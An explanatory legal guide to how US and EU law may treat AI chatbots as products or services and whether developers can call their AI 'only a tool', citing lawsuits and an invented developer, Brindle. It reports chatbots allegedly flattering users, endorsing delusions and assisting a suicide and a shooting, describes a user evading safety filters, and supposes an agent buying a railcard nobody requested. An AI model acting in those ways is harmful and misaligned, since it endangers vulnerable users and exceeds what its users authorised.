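A developer that cannot attribute a chatbot's answers to somebody else may still argue that the chatbot is a service rather than a product. In the US, this classification can determine whether an injured person must prove that the developer was careless. The EU has largely removed the distinction for software through a directive that covers products companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Under either set of rules, an investigator needs to know what the developer designed, what kind of harm followed and when the developer released the version that caused it.

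### What the label changes in a US lawsuit

Most US injury claims arise under state law, so the details vary by state. Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it generally applies only to products. A person hurt by a service usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm.

Two kinds of defect matter most for chatbots:

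- **Design defect.** The maker's plan for the product makes every copy unsafe. In California, the injured person can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, they can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.
- **Failure to warn.** The maker did not tell users about a danger that it knew of, or could have known of from the science of the time.

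Suppose Brindle, the invented developer, tests its chatbot in conversations of up to 50 messages, as other careful developers do, and finds no sign that it encourages delusions. After launch, researchers discover that in conversations of 500 messages it endorses a user's delusion in 30 of 100 trials. A different training method would have cut that to five. A user who came to harm before the discovery might lose a negligence claim, because Brindle tested as carefully as anyone expected. In California the same user could still win under strict liability, because the jury may judge the design in hindsight.

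The label would matter much less if Brindle had found the problem before launch and released the chatbot anyway, since that looks careless as well as defective. Lawyers rarely know at the start which situation they are in, so they plead both strict liability and negligence. The first four claims in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) are design defect and failure to warn, each pleaded once under each theory.

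Classifying a chatbot as a product does little to help a claimant whose loss is purely financial, such as a penalty paid after following bad tax advice, because US product liability generally covers injuries to people and damage to property but not such losses.

### Why software is hard to classify

US courts often consult the Restatements, summaries of the law by an association of judges, lawyers and academics. The second Restatement's examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair. The third defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used similarly enough to tangible personal property. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

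SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* gives reasons for treating social media as a product. Services are generally not mass-produced, and their providers usually deal directly with customers. A social media company, by contrast, supplies the same platform to billions of people, and no one at the company serves any of them individually.

This reasoning fits a chatbot fairly well, because every user gets answers from the same model. The developer can reply that each answer is tailored to the user, and that it runs the model on its own computers and never gives users a copy. But those facts mostly concern how the model is delivered, and a model that encourages delusions is just as dangerous when used through a browser as it would be if installed from a disc.

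The stronger reason for caution about calling a chatbot a product is that it produces words, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas and expression as products. One federal appeals court declined to extend strict liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons* books. If ideas were products, an author could owe damages for a harmful idea without having been careless.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

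The best-known US ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent about ten months talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from family life and believed the characters were real.

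Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that the chatbots' output was speech, which users had a constitutional right to receive. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the output with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

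On the first argument, the judge followed a Florida trial court that had treated Lyft's app as a product. A person hit by a Lyft driver had blamed the app's design, rather than any idea in it, for distracting the driver. The judge similarly separated Garcia's allegations about the chatbot app's design from those about the ideas in it.

| Allegation | Design or content? |
|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design |
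| It had no mechanism for reporting problems | Design |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design |
| The company programmed the characters to use human mannerisms, such as stuttering | Design |
| Characters had sexual conversations with Sewell | Content |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content |

The app counted as a product where the claims arose from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore continue with her product liability claims about the design, but not with claims about the ideas or expressions.

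The judge's explanation of how the two kinds of allegation relate is less convincing. The judge reasoned that the conversations may have harmed Sewell but were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Almost everything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design, so this reasoning could turn any complaint about content into one about design. The missing age check illustrates the difficulty, because the app's rating allowed children of 12 and over until August 2024, and a check that only enforced the rating would have admitted a 14-year-old. At trial, Garcia would have had to show that a safer app would have set a higher limit or given teenagers a different version.

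A practical test is whether the developer could fix the alleged defect without banning a particular idea. The developer could add an age check without doing so, but could satisfy a complaint that the chatbot should never discuss death only by banning that subject. Excessive agreement with users is a harder case, because training it away would change many answers without putting any subject off limits. It is better seen as a matter of design, since the complaint is about how the model responds to whatever the user believes.

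The negligence claim also survived. Garcia could not show that the company had custody of her son, as a hospital has custody of a patient, but the judge found another basis for a duty in the defendants' release of the app, which had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Character Technologies would therefore still have faced a lawsuit even if it had won the argument about the word "service".

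Google remained in the case as the possible maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. Google said the app contained no Google components. The judge agreed that using technology similar to Google's published work would not be enough. But Garcia alleged that the model was first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and computing services suited to the app developer's needs.

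*Garcia* is often cited as deciding more than it did. The judge had to accept Garcia's allegations as true, and did not find that the app was defective or had caused the death. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an early appeal, and the parties later settled, so no appeals court has reviewed the reasoning. One trial judge's ruling cannot confirm a national trend, although Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as confirming that courts are extending a design-centred analysis to AI systems. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, a critic of these lawsuits, suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope.

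### How courts divided social media into features

Social media companies had already argued that they were services, with mixed results. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", because it connects its users. The judge did not consider whether the recommendation algorithm or the newsfeed might be a product by itself.

Later that year, a federal judge in California asked whether each feature that the plaintiffs challenged was a product, and declined to classify whole platforms, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A feature could support a product claim if it was more like tangible property than like ideas or free expression.

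In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), a third judge rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim proceed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to the plaintiff for negligence, without any finding that either platform was a product. The verdict does not bind other courts, and Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports on preparations for another round of trials.

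If judges apply the feature-by-feature approach to chatbots, one chatbot could be a product for some purposes and not for others. Under this approach, Brindle's memory feature, which stores what users reveal about themselves, looks like a product, while an answer explaining a philosopher's view of suicide looks like expression. A plaintiff who blames "the chatbot" in general gives the judge little to classify, so the first task is to list the features and link each to the harm.

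### The ChatGPT cases in California

The question now matters most in San Francisco, where a judge is handling many lawsuits over ChatGPT together. The San Francisco Superior Court's 3 February order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated 12 cases from four counties as proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the coordination, but plaintiffs in two of the cases opposed it.

The lawyers who requested the coordination described eight of the cases. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) sets out, five concern deaths, of people aged between 16 and 48. The plaintiffs blame these features of ChatGPT's design:

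- a memory that accumulates intimate personal details;
- human-like mannerisms that convey empathy;
- heightened sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter and agree with users;
- a persistent effort to keep conversations going;
- availability at all hours, which could displace human relationships.

The list closely follows the distinction in *Garcia*, since none of its items is an idea, but the items are only the plaintiffs' allegations. Round-the-clock availability is the weakest item, because a telephone helpline can also be available at all hours and nobody would call that a defect. The plaintiffs would have to show how it combined with the other features to cause harm.

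OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", as National Law Review notes. The plaintiffs had proposed naming the proceeding "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". Its official name instead includes "product liability", but a court can coordinate cases under any name without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

*Garcia* does not bind the judge in San Francisco, because it was a federal ruling on Florida law. Other California trial rulings do not bind the judge either. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge thought the plaintiffs only had to allege at the start of the case that Uber's app was a product, though they would need evidence later. If the San Francisco judge took the same approach, the plaintiffs could get past the first stage without the judge fully deciding whether the chatbot is a product or a service.

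National Law Review raises the possibility that the usual design defect analysis does not fit a trained model, because nobody programs a particular answer. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. This is a good reason not to ask for the faulty line of code, but a jury can still compare two versions of a model without knowing how either chose its words. For example, Brindle's current version might endorse delusions in 30 of 100 long conversations, and an alternative in five. The comparison should also measure whether the alternative is worse in other ways, such as refusing more harmless requests.

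Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July 2026 that about two dozen lawsuits could soon become 50 or more. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* said the families were still learning whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's lawsuit while the state courts dealt with the mother's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal and state cases both include strict liability and negligence claims. The ruling concerned only the pause, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT is a product.

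### The Florida State University lawsuits

OpenAI made its most direct argument about whether ChatGPT is a product in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one", and also blamed the gunman's crime. OpenAI had denied having any duty to warn in an earlier motion, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

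The distinction in *Garcia* is harder to apply to these lawsuits than to the suicide cases. Brown (2026) writes in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously suggest murder. A claim that ChatGPT should not have supplied those facts is about content. But one victim's widow also alleges that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" between the gunman's messages, or that OpenAI never designed it to recognise such a threat. A missing warning system is much easier to describe as a design defect, though the widow would need to show that a feasible one would have detected this user without reporting thousands of harmless ones.

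### Claims that do not depend on the label

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Calling ChatGPT a service is a weak answer to a claim that OpenAI misled the public, because a company can mislead people about a service as easily as about a product.

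Calling a chatbot a service can even help a plaintiff, because it raises the question of what kind of service the chatbot provides. If the chatbot gives legal or medical advice, a plaintiff may compare it with a lawyer or doctor, who needs a licence and must meet professional standards.

Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026. A woman had settled a disability claim against the insurer and later tried to reopen it. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her and drafted filings for her, which cost the insurer money to answer, and that OpenAI was practising law without a licence. A product liability claim would have been a poor fit because the insurer's loss was financial.

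Other plaintiffs make the same point about medicine. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026), the parents of a student who died of an overdose call the chatbot an unlicensed medical adviser.

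These are allegations, and the argument has limits. A professional's duties normally run to the client, but ChatGPT was helping Nippon Life's opponent. States also differ on whether private people can sue over unlicensed practice or only the authorities can act. A developer can also argue that a chatbot, like a book about divorce law, is not practicing law. That comparison works for general explanations, but much less well when the chatbot reads a person's file and writes the motion.

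When a developer defends itself by calling its chatbot a service, an investigator should therefore ask what the service provides. If Brindle answers "medical guidance", it invites comparison with doctors. If it answers "computing power", that answer may contradict its own advertisements.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly counts software as a product, which lawyers had disputed under the 1985 law it replaces. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, whether the software runs on the user's device, in the cloud or under a software-as-a-service contract. Calling a chatbot "a software-based service" therefore does not exempt its developer from the directive.

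The directive still excludes services as such. A solicitor who uses a chatbot to prepare advice is providing a service, even though the chatbot is a product. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the resulting product.

Information is not a product, and this could become chatbot developers' main defence in Europe. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), decided under the old product liability law, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader suffered a skin reaction. The EU Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper defective.

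A chatbot developer could cite *KRONE* to argue that a dangerous answer is only bad information. But the newspaper in that case printed advice that a person had written, whereas a chatbot's software generates its answers. The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn after its release. This counterargument is strong when the model invents a dosage, but weaker when it accurately quotes a website that has the dosage wrong. No court has settled the point under the new directive.

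Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health, as well as damage to private property and the loss of private data. A user with diagnosed psychosis could qualify, but someone whom a chatbot merely upset could not. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own.

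The manufacturer of the finished product is liable. For an AI system, the directive's preamble treats the AI Act's "provider" as the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer agreed to include it and it made the product defective. A component can be intangible, so an AI model inside an application can be one. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

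Under the old law, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If Brindle releases a safe chatbot in February 2027 and an update in June makes it endorse delusions, Brindle cannot escape liability by showing that the chatbot was safe in February. The same is true if the chatbot becomes unsafe because Brindle neglected a necessary update.

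A developer cannot use its terms to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. A clause capping damages at $100 would not affect such a claim, although Brindle and a business customer could still agree on how to divide the cost between themselves.

### What a claimant in the EU has to prove

The claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users, so they can expect a chatbot for teenagers to be safer than one for programmers.

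Proving a defect in a model would be nearly impossible without the developer's records. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court then presumes certain facts unless the developer disproves them:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
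|---|---|
| The developer did not disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
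| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Under the second row, earlier classification mistakes can also hurt a company in a defect claim. If a company wrongly exempts its system from the AI Act's high-risk rules and so skips a required safety measure, an injured person could use that breach to establish the defect once those rules apply.

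A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. Brindle therefore could not rely on its own engineers' ignorance. It would also struggle to use this defence for false statements or excessive agreement, because researchers have studied both for years.

### When the directive applies

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the old law continues to govern earlier ones. This rule is easier to apply to a kettle than to a chatbot that changes every few weeks. A substantial modification can count as a new product, but a small correction probably does not. The version history will therefore be among the first documents to request, and it should show the date of each release and what it changed.

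Member states have until the same day to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person there faces the same obstacle as a courier under the Platform Work Directive, although the courts must interpret existing law in line with the new directive as far as they can. National versions should differ less than those of the Platform Work Directive, because states may add stricter or looser rules only where the text permits it. For example, they may restrict or remove the defence for undiscoverable defects.

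In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and courts would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Articles that describe the two directives as a package are out of date. Someone with a purely financial loss must rely on ordinary national rules on contracts and fault.

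### The proposed US AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also restrict the use of contracts to waive users' rights. Under the bill, a developer could not defeat a federal product claim by calling its chatbot a service, though the parties would still argue about whether the design was defective.

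The bill is not law, so a plaintiff cannot rely on it. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, when Durbin also leaves the Senate. Interest in the subject has continued, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

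### Brindle under both regimes

In this example, Brindle and the hospital-software firm each release a new version of their software in February 2027, and three harms follow that summer. The harms lead to different results for Brindle.

| Harm | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Brindle's chatbot endorses a user's delusions, and the user is hospitalised | Negligence; strict liability if the court treats the challenged feature as a product | Product liability, if the user has a medically recognised illness |
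| The hospital-software firm's application omits a drug allergy, and a patient is injured | Possible claims against the firm, and against Brindle as maker of a component | Product liability of the firm, and of Brindle if its model was defective |
| The debt-advice bot tells a subscriber to ignore a summons, and the subscriber loses money | Mainly contract, negligence or consumer law | National law on contracts and fault, because the loss is purely financial |

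In the first case, the label matters only in the US, and perhaps not much there. The user's lawyers should ask for Brindle's tests of long conversations, the date of each test and any safer version Brindle rejected. A negligence claim may be enough if the tests show that Brindle knew of the problem, but if they show that Brindle tested carefully and missed it, the lawyers need the chatbot to count as a product.

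In the second case, the patient could claim the full loss from either company under EU law if both the application and the model inside it were defective. If the loss were €300,000 and Brindle paid it all, Brindle could then seek a contribution from the firm. Brindle would not be liable if the defect came only from the firm's design or instructions. In the US, Brindle's liability would also depend on how much its engineers helped to integrate the model. Selling access through a standard interface is a weaker basis for liability than building a special version for hospitals.

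An expert could separate the two companies' contributions by having the original and fine-tuned models summarize the same 1,000 notes, each of which mentions an allergy. If the original model omits the allergy from 4 summaries and the fine-tuned model omits it from 60, the firm's fine-tuning is probably the main cause. If the original omits it from 55 and the fine-tuned model from 60, the problem was mostly in the model that Brindle supplied.

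The third case could change if the bot gave health advice, such as a user's "Sleep coach" bot in Brindle's store recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. The harm would be physical, and both regimes could apply. Character.AI also let users create characters by entering a name and a description, but Garcia alleged that such characters relied mainly on the company's own programming and training data. Brindle would face the same allegation if the user had typed only two sentences and the model had supplied the dose.

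## Testing the claim that the AI is only a tool

A developer can accept that its model wrote an answer, and even that its chatbot is a product, but still argue that the user is responsible for what followed. It can say that the AI was only a tool because the user chose the purpose and gave the instruction. Testing this claim means comparing what the user decided with what the developer built, knew and could have stopped.

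### How the tool claim differs from the intermediary claim

A developer that calls its AI only a tool is claiming that someone else chose the use, whereas an intermediary claims that someone else supplied the content. Suppose a fraudster asks the chatbot made by Brindle, the invented developer, for a polite letter requesting payment of an invoice, and sends it to 500 pensioners who owe nothing. Brindle's model wrote every word of the letter, so Brindle is not an intermediary for it. But Brindle has a strong claim that the chatbot was only a tool, because the letter would be harmless if the invoice were real, and only the fraudster knew that it was not.

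Section 230 and the DSA protect intermediaries by statute, but toolmakers have no equivalent general protection. In a US injury case, the claim that the AI is only a tool usually depends on the ordinary rules on what caused the harm, whether the defendant could foresee it and how to divide the fault, so it can succeed in part. If a jury put the loss at $1 million and the user's share of the fault at 40%, a developer in a state that divides damages by fault would still owe $600,000.

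### The case for the tool claim

People don't sue the maker of a word processor when someone uses it to write a ransom note. The maker cannot know what people will write, almost all of it is lawful, and a program that checked every document for criminal intent would be intrusive and often wrong. Likewise, a search engine shows the same page about poisons to a novelist, a murderer and a worried parent.

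US courts have accepted versions of the "only a tool" argument. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by people who bought its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing services that terrorists used in the same way as everyone else.

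A chatbot developer can rely on both cases when the complaint is that it offered a general-purpose chatbot at all. They help less when the complaint is about one long conversation. Sony had no further contact with a recorder after selling it, whereas a chatbot's developer runs the model throughout the conversation and may keep a record of it. A chatbot can also suggest text for a ransom note, which a word processor doesn't do.

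### GEMA v OpenAI and the song lyrics

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT produces output only in response to a prompt, so the user makes the copy and is legally responsible for it.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court rejected the claim that the AI is only a tool. The prompts were simple requests for the words of a named song. The court held OpenAI responsible for the reproduced lyrics because it had chosen the training data, designed the models and run them, and the lyrics came from the models. It also held that the models' parameters contained copies of the lyrics, and that these copies were an infringement even before anyone typed a prompt.

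The result would be less certain if the user had contributed more, for instance by pasting in the first verse and asking for corrections. The judgment is also from a court of first instance and was open to appeal when issued, so anyone relying on it should check for a later decision by Munich's higher court.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had coached him. In its answer of 25 November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the company's list of possible causes, which includes "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

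In its defense, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, it also said that he had disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters. Claims Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

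The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was built to work (PC Gamer). The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that self-harm flags on the account rose tenfold. The centre advised the family's lawyers, so a court would want to see the flags themselves.

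Under California law, the misuse defence defeats a product claim completely only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is good evidence that it foresaw this use. It would be unfair to treat the ban as an admission of carelessness, since that would give companies a reason to stop writing such rules. But once a company has foreseen a danger, the natural question is whether its precautions were good enough.

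The 100 referrals could help either side. They are evidence that the safeguard worked many times, but also that the system kept detecting the danger and the conversations continued. A judge would need the full record, including the date of each referral and what the chatbot wrote next. If the chatbot gave a helpline number and then helped with the plan, the referral would count for little. If Adam had convincingly said that he was writing a story, OpenAI's position would be better, though it would still have to explain why its systems were flagging the account.

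No court has decided whether the defence succeeds. Most of the facts above are allegations by one side or the other, and OpenAI filed the full conversations under seal.

### The Florida shooting and a third party's crime

The lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University concern a user who harmed other people. OpenAI argues, according to Law360's summary, that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In an earlier motion, it also said that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

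When a deliberate crime follows someone else's mistake, American courts often treat the crime alone as the legal cause of the harm. A shop that sells a kitchen knife, for example, is not normally liable if the buyer stabs someone. The main exception is when the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a locksmith fits a lock that doesn't work and a burglar gets in. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that OpenAI should have expected violence by users and guarded against it.

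Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured in the shooting, makes one version of that case in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). She alleges that ChatGPT identified weapons from the gunman's pictures and explained how they worked, told him when the student union was busy, and discussed how many victims it would take to attract national attention. Another plaintiff, the widow of a man killed in the shooting, has replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

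OpenAI's argument is convincing for each fact taken alone, because a gun manual or a campus website could supply most of them. It is weaker for the conversation as a whole, because a librarian who answered all those questions for one visitor in one week would probably become alarmed. The court has to decide whether the law holds a chatbot's developer to the same standard.

The complaint also argues that OpenAI had control. It describes flattery as a design feature that engineers can increase or reduce, and cites an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too agreeable. It also quotes OpenAI's description of a process in which a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and can ban accounts or alert the police.

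Both pieces of evidence date from after the shooting, which happened on 17 April 2025. OpenAI released the flattering update eight days later and published its description of the review process that August. Both are evidence of what OpenAI could do in 2025, but the plaintiffs still need documents showing how the model behaved, and who was reviewing conversations, on or before 17 April.

Florida's attorney general wants to settle the matter by statute. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes a proposal for heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring of companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. The proposal does not affect the existing lawsuits.

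### When a company says that the AI acted by itself

Some companies have tried to avoid responsibility for their AI without blaming the user. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

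In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

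*Moffatt* does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal little evidence about how the chatbot worked. The case is still a useful example for a company that buys a chatbot from a supplier. The customer dealt with Air Canada, so it made no difference to him who had built the software. Whether the airline could recover its loss from a supplier would depend on their contract.

California has barred a similar argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously" caused the harm. If the hospital-software firm's application omitted a patient's allergy, then in a California lawsuit Brindle, the firm and the hospital would all be barred from arguing that the AI had acted alone.

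AB 316 removes only the argument that a defendant is not responsible because no human chose the AI's particular action. It does not make anyone liable, so the injured person must still prove a claim. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A developer can therefore argue that the user misused the chatbot, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

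The claim that an AI is only a tool is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it is autonomous, because the first implies that a person decided what the AI did and the second implies that nobody did. If a developer makes both claims about the same event, the record of who decided each step should show which is closer to the truth.

### Agents that choose their own steps

The claim that the AI is only a tool is harder to judge when an AI agent searches, compares, fills in forms and pays in a single task. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses and can change as it works. The claim is therefore strongest for the goal and weakest for a step the user neither requested nor expected.

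Suppose a user tells Brindle's agent to book the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday. In 40 steps, the agent finds a €60 ticket, then notices that holders of a €79 annual railcard pay only €40, and buys both. The user asked for the ticket, but Brindle is as responsible for the railcard as the user is, because the agent minimized the ticket price and ignored the total, which rose from €60 to €119. The log should show whether the agent asked for approval before it bought the card. If the user clicked "yes" on a screen that showed the full price, the claim that the agent is only a tool is again mostly convincing.

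The railway may have a claim to its money in either case. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law under which the user of an automated contracting system is responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was not acting as intended. A model law has no force until a country adopts it, but the rule sensibly protects a seller who saw only an ordinary order. The user could then try to recover the €79 from Brindle.

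### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on whether an agent is the user's instrument or the company's service is Amazon's suit against Perplexity over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. According to PPC Land, Amazon alleged that it had put up a technical barrier that August and that Perplexity had released an update within 24 hours to get round it. Amazon also said it had twice told Perplexity's chief executive that the access was unauthorised.

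Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The same appeals court held in that case that a website can shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with it, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026 that kept the assistant out of its customers' accounts.

The appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026 because of how the software works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. On the evidence before the judges, those servers never contacted Amazon directly. The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's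 computers, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

Another reason for the judges' caution was that the statute also creates crimes, so under Amazon's reading ordinary shoppers might have risked prosecution for using an agent. The judges also thought the injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

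Developers who cite this ruling for the word "tool" should also mention its limits. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court interpreted one word, "access", on one set of facts. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including injury claims. An agent that ran on its developer's computers and logged in to Amazon from there would also be a different case.

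Eric Goldman, commenting on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to examine how much a provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the actor past a point that nobody has yet defined. Goldman compares two older disputes. In one, a cable company escaped liability for recordings stored on its own equipment because customers pressed the button to record. In the other, Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and apparently kept helping them use it.

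Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' "rogue actions" (MLex, 2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon proves that the servers did more than the judges believed, the main factual basis of the August ruling would be in doubt.

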